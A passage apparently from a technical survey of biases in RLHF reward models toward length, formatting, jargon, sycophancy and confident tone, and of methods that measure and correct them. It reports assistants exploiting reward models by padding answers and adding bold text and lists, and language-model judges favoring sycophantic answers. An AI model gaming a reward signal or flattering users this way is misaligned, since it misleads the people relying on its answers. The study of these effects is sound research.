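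These estimates depend on how the rewriter, GPT-4o, lengthens a response. It might repeat itself, use longer phrases or supply new facts, and the "effect of length" is the average effect of whatever it does. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that changing the rewriting instruction changes the attribute being measured.

### Comparing reward models with people

RATE shows what a reward model rewards, but people have to judge the same pairs to show whether they share its preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for three features of form (length, structure such as lists, and jargon) and two of content (sycophancy and vagueness).

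For each feature, they took 100 queries and had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to increase the feature, and rewrite it again to reduce the feature. As in RATE, they compared the two rewrites and discarded the original. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated queries that express an opinion, and for vagueness they used technical questions about language research.

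Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features, and three of the researchers judged those for vagueness because the questions required expertise. The researchers tested three language-model judges and four reward models trained on the same public dataset, Skywork. They report "skew", which is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and "miscalibration", which is how often its choice differs from the human majority's.

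The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. On the pairs testing jargon and those testing vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority more than half the time, so choosing at random would have matched people's choices about as often.

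The two measures can diverge. Reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but so did people, and miscalibration was only about 15%. Two judges who each independently chose the list in 89.5% of pairs would disagree on only 19% of them, so the low miscalibration for structure mainly reflects a shared preference for lists. For sycophancy, the reward models' overall rate was also similar to people's, but miscalibration was about 40% because the models and people often chose the sycophantic version in different pairs.

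The language-model judges had different weaknesses. They preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, and their preferences on length and vagueness also differed widely from people's.

Across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Someone who inferred principle weights from these reward models would conclude that the features are desirable, even though people on average slightly disliked them.

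People's choices also differed when the features were isolated. In a sample of the Skywork training data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, people preferred that response 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% for rewritten pairs. Jargon in ordinary responses may accompany expertise that people value, although the two sets of pairs also differ in their prompts and judges. Similarly, people often favor longer responses in ordinary feedback data, but they usually chose the shorter version when GPT-4o was told to add length and change nothing else.

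Off-target changes could explain part of these gaps. The paper's example of a length rewrite adds phrases such as "muscular fortification" to a plain sentence about exercise, so people may have rejected the style as well as the length. In its example of vagueness, the vague answer is a series of labeled points and the specific one is continuous prose. Since the reward models strongly favor structure, some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists. A second rewrite doesn't cancel this effect if rewriting tends to turn broad overviews into lists and specific explanations into prose.

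### Retraining the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with further training. They found pairs in the training data where neither response had the feature, added the feature to the rejected response, and kept the original preference label. These new pairs taught the model that a worse response is still worse when jargon or padding is added. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. Other training methods also use counterfactual pairs, but this one shows how a diagnosis of bias can be used to correct it.

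Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The results varied by feature:

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
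| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero, and the researchers themselves supplied the human labels for vagueness. For length, the rate at which the models preferred the longer version moved much closer to people's overall rate, but the models hardly improved at predicting in which pairs people would prefer it.

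Miscalibration rose for structure and sycophancy because the new pairs always penalized these features. The reward models had already matched people's liking for structure and had favored sycophancy slightly less often than people did, so the training made them favor both features too little. The method assumes that more of a feature is never a reason to prefer a response, but the human judgments show that people sometimes prefer responses with lists.

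### Formatting preferences from a few hundred pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, isolated formatting by removing it. They collected responses that contained a particular pattern, took the pattern out, and compared the two versions in 200 pairs per pattern. A judge with no preference would choose the formatted version 50% of the time:

| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
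|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

All four favored bold text, but emojis and links were each favored by some and disfavored by others. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with emojis in 87% of pairs and FsfairX in 15%, while emoji use had almost no relationship with people's choices in the Chatbot Arena data. Retraining FsfairX to produce OffsetBias weakened its preference for bold text but strengthened its preference for lists.

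People did not judge these pairs, so the table shows only what the models reward. It is also based on single rewrites in one direction, from formatted to plain. This matters more for lists than for bold text, because turning list items into a paragraph may require new sentences, while a program can remove bold without changing the words.

The same researchers measured how little data it takes to create such a preference. They started with 71,600 preference pairs from which they had removed every response containing bold text or lists. A reward model trained on these pairs chose lists 51% of the time and bold text 57.5% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred response had the formatting and the rejected version did not:

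| Share of added pairs | Chooses lists | Chooses bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The smallest addition, about 100 pairs, raised the preference for lists by 20 points. One likely reason is that the other pairs contained no lists, so nothing in the data offset the new ones. A strong formatting preference in a reward model may therefore come from a small part of its training data and be weak evidence of what most of the judges wanted.

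Assistants trained with these reward models used more bold text and lists than before. The increase was larger with methods that repeatedly generate and score new responses during training, since these give the assistant more chances to find what the reward model scores highly. Bold text and lists became more common even when the reward model was trained without any added pairs.

### How tone and length affect human raters

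So far, people's choices have served as the standard for judging reward models. Controlled experiments show that people's judgments of quality can be wrong too.

Hosking and colleagues varied tone by instructing models from 2023 to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. They compared the share of answers that crowdworkers marked as containing a factual error with the share they found themselves:

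| Style of answer | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported less than a third as many. The crowdworkers rated the three styles in the opposite order from the one the researchers found in their checks. A factuality score based on such ratings would reward an assertive tone, and no regression on the scores could recover the true order.

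The researchers' rates are imprecise because each is based on roughly 60 answers or fewer. The instructions also changed more than tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% with the instruction to be cautious, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues therefore excluded the refusals and checked the facts themselves. Without those checks, they could not have told whether crowdworkers were misjudging assertive answers or correctly noticing that those answers contained fewer errors.

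Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, constructed the combinations that ordinary feedback data often lack, such as short correct answers and long wrong ones. GPT-4 wrote twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, the factual errors and the quality of the English, and the researchers corrected versions that didn't fit. Crowdworkers, a group of 20 more highly educated annotators whom the paper calls experts, and two language models then compared them. The results are Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which higher is better:

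| Version | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |

Crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which gives the flawed answer an expected score of about 58% in a direct comparison, counting ties as half. Experts rated the short correct answer higher, with an expected score of about 69%.

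The table also suggests that the two groups differed because crowdworkers gave less weight to errors or failed to notice them. Both groups had nearly the same preference for length. Between two correct answers, the longer one had an expected score of about 67% with crowdworkers and 68% with experts. But between two long answers, one correct and one with major errors, the correct one had an expected score of 59% with crowdworkers and 83% with experts. GPT-4 fell between the two groups, penalizing major errors heavily but still rating long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones.

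These effects reflect content as well as length, since an answer with half the words usually contains less information. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, a study of models that judge speech quality. They recorded synthetic voices reading a concise sentence and a richer one with the same meaning. The models' average preference for the richer version was 0.71, where 0.5 means no preference. When the concise recording was made equally long by adding silence, the models' preference for it over the unpadded version was only 0.41. Repeating its words instead gave 0.46. The models were therefore responding to the richer wording, not to duration. Listeners' preference for the richer version was 0.55, not clearly different from chance.

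The same study shows why agreement between people and a model doesn't prove that a preference reflects quality. When the researchers raised a recording's volume by 6 decibels and changed nothing else, the judges' preference for the louder clip was 0.58, and the listeners' was 0.61.

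## Removing length and style from the reward model's score

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected reward models by retraining them on rewritten pairs. Other methods change how the model turns a response into a score, without needing new preference pairs. Developers use these methods to stop assistants from learning to pad their answers. The methods also affect principle weights, because weights inferred from a corrected model reflect the correction as well as the judges' preferences.

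Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, show how little some reward models depend on the prompt. They trained six reward models on public conversation data, then replaced each test prompt with a random one. The models still picked the same response in over 85% of pairs, and their accuracy stayed near 60%. Always choosing the longer response would have been about as accurate, since it was the preferred one in 59.8% of the test pairs. Length may not explain every unchanged choice, because a reader can often tell which of two answers is better written without seeing the prompt. But the models' scores also rose almost linearly with length.

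### Subtracting a length curve after training

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a reward model's score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias, they collect the scores of many responses and fit a smooth curve, r̂, which gives the typical score at each length. The method is locally weighted regression: the curve's value at 200 words, for example, depends mostly on responses of about 200 words. They then subtract the difference that the curve predicts:

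corrected difference = [r(A) − r(B)] − [r̂(length of A) − r̂(length of B)]

Suppose response A scores 0.8 points more than response B, but responses as long as A typically score 1.0 point more than responses as long as B. Subtracting that 1.0 from 0.8 gives a corrected difference of −0.2, so B ranks higher.

The method needs no training and can process 300,000 scores in about 30 seconds on one processor. It raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. A simpler alternative, the length penalty, subtracts a fixed amount per character from every score, regardless of the model's actual bias.

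The curve equals the bias only if longer responses are, on average, no better than shorter ones. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared both corrections on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of good and bad answers. In its Easy pairs the better answer has the more elaborate style, and in its Hard pairs the worse answer does. The table shows the accuracy of two open reward models:

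| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Length curve | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Length curve | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

A model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on Easy and Hard pairs. The length curve brought GRM close to that balance but made FsfairX favor the plainer answer, with no gain in overall accuracy.

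The correction did worse in a test on mathematics. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a reward model that scores each step of a solution, and used the model to choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. On the MATH500 problems, accuracy fell from 44.8% to 39.0%, and the chosen solutions became slightly longer.

One possible reason is that the curve pools all prompts. Hard problems may have long solutions with low scores, even if longer solutions to any single problem score higher. The pooled curve would then slope downward, and subtracting it would strengthen the preference for length within each problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a correction fitted across prompts may not work when a model chooses among answers to the same prompt.

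### When better answers are longer

A small example shows what happens when the assumption about length and quality fails. As before, T and L are response A's leads in thoroughness and length, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Suppose that only thoroughness matters to people, but the reward model also gives b points for each unit of length:

score difference = T + b·L

Because thorough answers tend to be longer, the difference in scores rises by 0.6 + b points for each unit of length. The length curve can't tell these two parts apart and subtracts both:

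corrected difference = T + b·L − (0.6 + b)·L = T − 0.6·L

The result is the same for every value of b. A reward model with no length bias at all (b = 0) ends up penalizing length, and a response that leads by 0.5 in thoroughness and 1 in length now loses. If T and L follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs in which the less thorough response wins is:

| Points per unit of length (b) | Wrong before correction | Wrong after correction |
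|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20.5% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 20.5% |
| 1 | 14.8% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 22.6% | 20.5% |

The correction helps only if the model rewards length more than about twice as much as thoroughness. If thoroughness and length were uncorrelated, the correction would remove the bias exactly.

The correction also changes the weights a researcher would infer. Regressing the corrected score on thoroughness alone gives thoroughness a weight of 0.64, although its true weight is 1. Adding length to the regression recovers the true weight and gives length a weight of −0.6. Subtracting a length curve is therefore no substitute for including length in the regression.

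The right amount to subtract is b, the effect of length with thoroughness held fixed. Scores and lengths alone aren't enough to estimate b, so RATE estimates such effects from rewritten responses.

### Changing signals inside the model

Shinoda and colleagues' own method, CIRM, acts on individual neurons in the reward model. It covers five surface features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of a response's words that also appear in the query.

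Using 500 examples from RewardBench, Shinoda and colleagues find the neurons whose activations have the strongest positive and negative correlations with each feature. When the model scores a new response, they replace those neurons' activations with their median values, m*:

corrected difference = r(A, m*) − r(B, m*)

The method treats the neurons as causal mediators and estimates how the response affects the score other than through them. The edit changes fewer than 2% of the model's neurons, most of them in the early layers.

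CIRM mostly avoided the trade-off between Easy and Hard pairs, but its effects were small. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX. On the RewardBench pairs in which the shorter answer was better, both models gained only about 0.1 points. The method can also remove credit that an answer deserves, because a neuron that tracks length may also track completeness.

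CIRM had a larger effect on one assistant trained with the corrected scores. When GRM was used to label training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, correcting its scores with CIRM raised the assistant's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5% to 41.9% and its raw win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%, without shortening its answers. Using a length penalty instead raised the length-controlled rate to 44.5%, but made the answers 28% shorter and lowered the raw win rate to 40.2%.

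Fein and colleagues remove a direction instead of fixing individual neurons. A reward model represents each response as a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from it. They average h over verbose correct answers and over concise ones, take the difference as the "length direction" p (scaled to length 1), and subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h_corrected = h − (p · h)·p

Estimating p requires some rewritten answers, but the reward model itself needs no retraining.

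### Reward models that penalize long answers

Fein and colleagues tested this on grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem they had an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a verbose version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. The table shows how often five reward models scored the correct answer above the incorrect one:

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, after correction |
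|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, performed at chance when the answers were similar in length and chose the correct answer far more often when it was much longer. The four newer models had the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B identified correct answers 25 percentage points less often when they were verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove the preference for length. Some of the drop may also come from mistakes or clumsy additions in the verbose versions, which a small language model wrote.

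The correction reduced the gap for all five models, though not significantly for Skywork-Llama-8B. The models' accuracy on concise answers changed by less than one percentage point, except for DeBERTa's, which fell from 49.5% to 45.8%.

Skywork-Llama-8B is also an example of how the correlation between score and length can suggest the wrong direction for a model's length bias. On RewardBench 2, a newer and broader version of RewardBench, its scores correlated positively with length (0.27), even though added length lowered its scores on mathematics. Better answers in that benchmark may be longer, or the model may treat length differently outside mathematics. The length-direction correction raised the correlation slightly, to 0.31. A method that aimed for zero correlation would have pushed the model further toward short answers.

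The researchers also corrected the models' preference against expressed uncertainty. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models chose those answers over incorrect ones 22.6 percentage points less often on average. Removing an "uncertainty direction" brought this penalty close to zero for four of the models and slightly reversed it for DeBERTa. A researcher who infers a weight on honesty from the uncorrected models could underestimate it if honest answers more often include expressions of doubt.

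### Separating length from quality during training

Other methods train the reward model to separate quality from length. ODIN (2024), an early example, gives the model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training discourages the quality output from correlating with length, and developers use only that output as the reward.

Like the length penalty, ODIN measures the relationship between length and reward as a straight line. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, let a small neural network learn the shape of the curve. They first train an ordinary reward model and allow it to acquire a length bias. The small network then learns to predict the model's scores, r, from length alone. Finally, they continue training the reward model with a penalty on the correlation ρ between its scores and these predictions, r̂:

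loss = preference loss + |ρ(r, r̂)|

The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. Training switches between the two networks every eight steps so that the small one can detect any remaining length bias. The learned curve rose steeply for short responses, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones. A straight line would therefore remove too little credit from some responses and too much from others.

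On HH-RLHF data, the method lowered accuracy in pairs where people preferred the longer response, raised it where they preferred the shorter one, and slightly reduced it overall. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the loss of a shortcut, because a model can do well on the first group, which makes up 58% of the pairs, just by favoring length. But a method that removed credit the longer responses deserved would produce the same pattern of accuracy on these labels.

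In mathematics, researchers can label each reasoning step as correct or incorrect. CoLD, a method from Zheng and colleagues, uses these labels to train a reward model together with a second network that estimates the length bias. It then subtracts the estimated bias and a small length penalty from the reward model's score. With solutions written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, average accuracy over two test sets rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the chosen solutions became 41% shorter. With solutions from two weaker models, accuracy rose by about one point. The reward models that CoLD corrected favored longer steps, but the newer models in Fein and colleagues' tests penalized longer answers, so developers need to measure the direction of the bias before correcting it.

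Cai and colleagues object to forcing quality and length to be unrelated, because users sometimes ask for a particular length. Their method, Rc-BT, adds length instructions to existing preference data so that the reward model learns to distinguish a prompt's content requirements from its length requirements. A later section covers the broader case for keeping some credit for length.

### Splitting a response into causal and non-causal parts

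The methods so far require developers to name the surface feature they want to remove. CausalRM, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, aims to avoid this. It splits the model's internal representation of a response into a "causal" part, which determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part, meant to hold features such as length. Four pressures shape the split:

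- The causal part must predict people's choices.
- A penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold.
- The two parts together must contain enough information to reconstruct the original representation.
- An additional network tries to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while training changes that part to make the prediction fail.

None of these pressures identifies length as non-causal. If people tend to choose longer responses, length helps predict their choices, so the first pressure moves it into the causal part and the fourth moves it out of the non-causal part. The limit on information may still remove length if it adds little to the prediction. Yang and colleagues report that their model was less sensitive to length and sycophancy than standard ones, but the objective alone doesn't guarantee this.

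Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use the prompt to decide what counts as relevant. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a response. Each training prompt has four responses, so the decoder learns what the answers to one prompt share, while differences in their style tend to average out. The reconstruction error, s, is small when a response closely reflects its prompt. The researchers add the error to the training objective:

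loss = −log sigmoid([r(preferred) − r(rejected)] + k·[s(preferred) − s(rejected)])

In the paper's analysis, the trained model's reward equals an ordinary reward minus k times the error, so responses that reflect the prompt score higher. A 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

The decoder's error was smaller for the original response than for a stylistic rewrite in 87.7% of test pairs, but it did no better than chance at distinguishing preferred responses from rejected ones. It therefore measures relevance to the prompt and little else that people value. It also treats safe refusals as off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term when the preferred response has a much larger error than the rejected one.

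Their theory assumes that stylistic features are independent of the prompt. Length often depends on the prompt, since a request for a detailed plan calls for a longer answer than a request for a date. In such cases, length can indicate that a response fits its prompt.

### Reward models with explicit weights

A few reward models compute the score as a visible weighted sum, so researchers can read the weights instead of inferring them from choices.

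ArmoRM (2024), one of the models in the rewriting experiments, first predicts ratings for separate attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. It then adds them up with weights that depend on the prompt. Before adding, it subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the other attributes:

corrected attribute = attribute − λ·verbosity

Its developers chose each λ so that the corrected attribute has zero correlation with verbosity. If all ratings have variance 1 and the correlation is Pearson's, λ equals the attribute's original correlation with verbosity.

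Suppose honesty and thoroughness each have a weight of 0.5 and verbosity has none of its own. Honesty is uncorrelated with verbosity, while thoroughness has a correlation of 0.6 with it. The score is then

0.5·honesty + 0.5·(thoroughness − 0.6·verbosity) = 0.5·honesty + 0.5·thoroughness − 0.3·verbosity

The score includes a penalty on verbosity that the listed weights don't reflect, so the two principles don't count equally even though their weights are equal. A response that is one unit more honest gains 0.5 points. A response that is one unit more thorough, with the extra verbosity that usually accompanies thoroughness, gains only 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. A researcher needs the λ values as well as the weights to compare principles.

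The correction also depends on the data used to set λ. If thoroughness and verbosity have a correlation of only 0.2 in a new set of responses, subtracting 0.6 times verbosity gives the corrected attribute a correlation of −0.38 with verbosity. The reward model would then penalize long answers in that set.

Models like ArmoRM require ratings for every attribute, which are expensive to collect. SARM, which Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, learns its features without them. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to find differences between responses, turns the activations of a language model's middle layer into a large set of features. Only about 0.3% of these can be active for any one response. The reward is a weighted sum of the features' activations:

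r = w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ + …

Here z₁ is how strongly the first feature is active and w₁ is its weight. The researchers train the weights and the layers below them on ordinary preference pairs, and GPT-4o names each feature from examples of text that activate it. Developers can then raise or lower a single weight, which changes a response's score only if that feature is active in it.

SARM's weights are visible, but interpreting them takes care. The feature described as "calculations and programming" has a weight of +0.000801, which means little unless we know how large its activations are. The feature may also respond to format. Two of the three text samples printed for it contain a boxed final answer, a common convention in mathematical writing, so part of its weight could reward that convention. And because SARM learns its weights from people's choices, the weight on a feature for thoroughness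 can partly reflect a preference for length, just as the weight on a principle score does in an ordinary regression.

### BiasReducer and pairs where style and quality conflict

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the final step of a reward model, where weights w turn the internal representation h into a score. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. An encoder learns to measure each attribute from h, using ordinary preference pairs and controlled rewrites.

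For each attribute they compute C, the covariance between h and the attribute's measured strength, and remove some of the weights' dependence on it:

w_new = w − λ·[(w · C)/(C · C)]·C

At λ = 1, the new score has zero covariance with the measured attribute in the source data, which is also the goal of ArmoRM's correction. Larger values make the covariance change sign. The researchers choose the value that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by no more than two percentage points. For each new dataset, the method selects up to four edits, based on how strongly the scores vary with each attribute and how much each edit would change the scores. It doesn't require labels showing which responses people preferred.

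The direction that the autoencoder uses to represent an attribute was not enough to correct for that attribute. Editing along it raised accuracy by only about half a point on each benchmark, while a single edit along C raised accuracy by 6 to 16 points.

They tested the full method on five reward models, using three benchmarks in which surface features conflict with the preferred answer:

| Benchmark | Original accuracy | After BiasReducer |
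|---|---|---|
| Hard pairs from RM-Bench | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% |

Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which one response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other, had at least as much formatting, and lost the vote. The original reward models scored the longer, losing response higher about two thirds of the time.

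People chose the shorter response in every one of these pairs, so a model that always picked the shorter response would score 100%. A higher score could therefore mean that the edit removed a bias or introduced the opposite one. RM-Bench's Hard pairs have a similar limitation. With the length curve, FsfairX's accuracy on those pairs rose by 30 points while its overall accuracy stayed the same. The two-point limit on lost accuracy gives some protection against introducing the opposite bias, and a matching set of pairs in which people chose the longer response would test for it directly.

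The researchers also tested the edit without relying on such selected pairs. They trained two small assistants with the original and edited versions of one reward model, separately, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers from 1 to 10. Training with the original model lengthened Qwen3-4B's answers from an average of 274 words to 331 but barely changed their rating (4.24 to 4.29). With the edited model, the answers averaged 285 words and a rating of 4.53. For Llama-3.2-3B, the two reward models led to nearly equal ratings (4.02 and 4.01), but answers averaged 291 words with the edited model and 318 with the original.

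## Training on response pairs that isolate one principle

Correcting a reward model's score for length can remove credit that longer responses deserve. Developers can instead add training pairs whose responses differ in how well they follow one principle but match in length and style, or pairs that differ only in length or style. If people label these pairs, researchers can also use them to measure principle weights directly.

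### Four versions of each response

To separate thoroughness from length, a researcher could write four versions of a response to each prompt: thorough and long, thorough and short, shallow and long, and shallow and short. People would then compare the versions in pairs.

Let w_T be the log-odds that thoroughness adds to a short response, and w_L the log-odds that length adds to a shallow one. The interaction, w_TL, is the extra gain or loss when a response is both thorough and long. The example below uses values of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.3, so thoroughness helps a short response more than a long one:

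| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Example | Chance that the first version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough short vs. shallow short | w_T | 0.6 | 65% |
| Thorough long vs. shallow long | w_T + w_TL | 0.3 | 57% |
| Shallow long vs. shallow short | w_L | 0.4 | 60% |
| Thorough long vs. thorough short | w_L + w_TL | 0.1 | 52% |
| Thorough long vs. shallow short | w_T + w_L + w_TL | 0.7 | 67% |
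| Thorough short vs. shallow long | w_T − w_L | 0.2 | 55% |

When both versions are equally long, only thoroughness can explain the choice. The effect of thoroughness is 0.6 among short responses and 0.3 among long ones, and the difference is the interaction. Comparisons between equally thorough versions isolate length in the same way.

Each comparison in the bottom two rows changes both thoroughness and length, but the two together can be used to calculate the average effect of each feature. The average effect of thoroughness is half the sum of 0.7 and 0.2, or 0.45, and the average effect of length is half their difference, or 0.25. Ordinary preference data contain many pairs of a thorough, long response and a shallow, short one, but far fewer pairs of a thorough, short response and a shallow, long one.

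The design needs fewer pairs because it removes the correlation between the features and lets the researcher make the differences large. The next table shows roughly how many pairs are needed to estimate the average effects of both thoroughness and length with a standard error of 0.05 per standard deviation. It assumes independent choices that are close to even:

| Source of the pairs | Pairs needed |
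|---|---|
| Ordinary data, correlation of 0.9 | 8,400 |
| Ordinary data, correlation of 0.6 | 2,500 |
| Designed pairs, differences of one standard deviation | 1,600 |
| Designed pairs, differences of two standard deviations | 400 |

With pairs of equal length, estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect of thoroughness takes four times as many pairs, because the interaction is the difference between two estimates rather than their average.

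The researcher sets how thorough each response is, so they also don't need a judge to score thoroughness. They still have to check that the versions differ as intended. For example, a short thorough response has to pack its points more densely than a long one, and readers may dislike the density.

Wu and Aji's experiment came close to this design but covered only 40 questions. Bharadwaj and colleagues had people compare only two versions of each answer. Methods that train reward models on much larger sets of altered pairs typically use a rule to assign the labels.

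### Responses taken from other prompts

Robust Reward Modeling (RRM), a 2024 method, creates new pairs without rewriting any responses. As Srivastava, Singh and colleagues explain in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), it pairs a response to the prompt with a response to a different prompt and labels the relevant one as better. The irrelevant response can be just as long and polished, so length and polish alone are poor predictors of the label.

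From pairs in which one response is off-topic, a reward model can learn that relevance matters, but not how thoroughness differs from accuracy, because the off-topic response fails on both.

### Crome: changing one attribute at a time

Srivastava and colleagues' own method, Crome, makes narrower changes. It starts with about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, reads a prompt and its two responses and names five attributes that matter for that prompt, such as accuracy or clarity.
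2. Gemini makes the preferred response worse on one attribute at a time and the rejected response better on one attribute at a time. By rule, an original beats its degraded version and loses to its improved version.
3. The researchers take pairs of responses, both original and rewritten, attach them to an unrelated prompt, and label them as ties.
4. A language model checks the rewrites. The researchers then discard new pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles well, such as those where it gives the correct response at least an 80% chance of winning.

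The final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original. For the ties, training adds a loss that depends on the difference d between the two scores:

tie loss = −½·[log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)]

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. It rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points.

The ties address a side effect of rewriting. When Gemini makes a response clearer, the rewrite may also be longer, and the reward model could learn to reward the length. Neither version is useful under an unrelated prompt, so labeling the pair a tie teaches the reward model to ignore the difference in length.

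However, the ties cover only irrelevant responses, so a reward model could fit them perfectly by learning that length counts only when a response is relevant. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant. Such a model could still favor bullet points in ordinary answers.

They compared three ways of training a Bradley-Terry reward model based on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. One of their tests, reWordBench, changes RewardBench's texts in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding spaces around punctuation:

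| Training data | UltraFeedback (held out) | RewardBench overall | RewardBench Chat-Hard | RewardBench Safety | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6% | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| With RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| With Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 69.8% |

Crome's largest gain was in safety, while RRM did better on difficult chat questions. Accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which share the training data's correlations, barely changed.

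In a further test, Crome and an ordinary reward model each picked the best of 32 answers to every prompt. GPT-4 rated Crome's pick better in 45% of cases and the ordinary model's better in 22%, with ties in the rest. The researchers had told GPT-4 to put content ahead of style, formatting and length, so the result doesn't show which answers people would prefer.

Training without the tied pairs lowered accuracy on both RewardBench and reWordBench. With Gemini as the rewriter, and a version of the reward model that takes both responses as input together, Crome scored 5.3 points higher than RRM on RewardBench and 8.0 points higher on reWordBench. With Gemma-3-27B, a weaker rewriter, those leads shrank to 2.6 and 3.2 points. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method itself helps, but at least half of the original lead seems to have depended on the stronger rewriter.

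### Separating length from content

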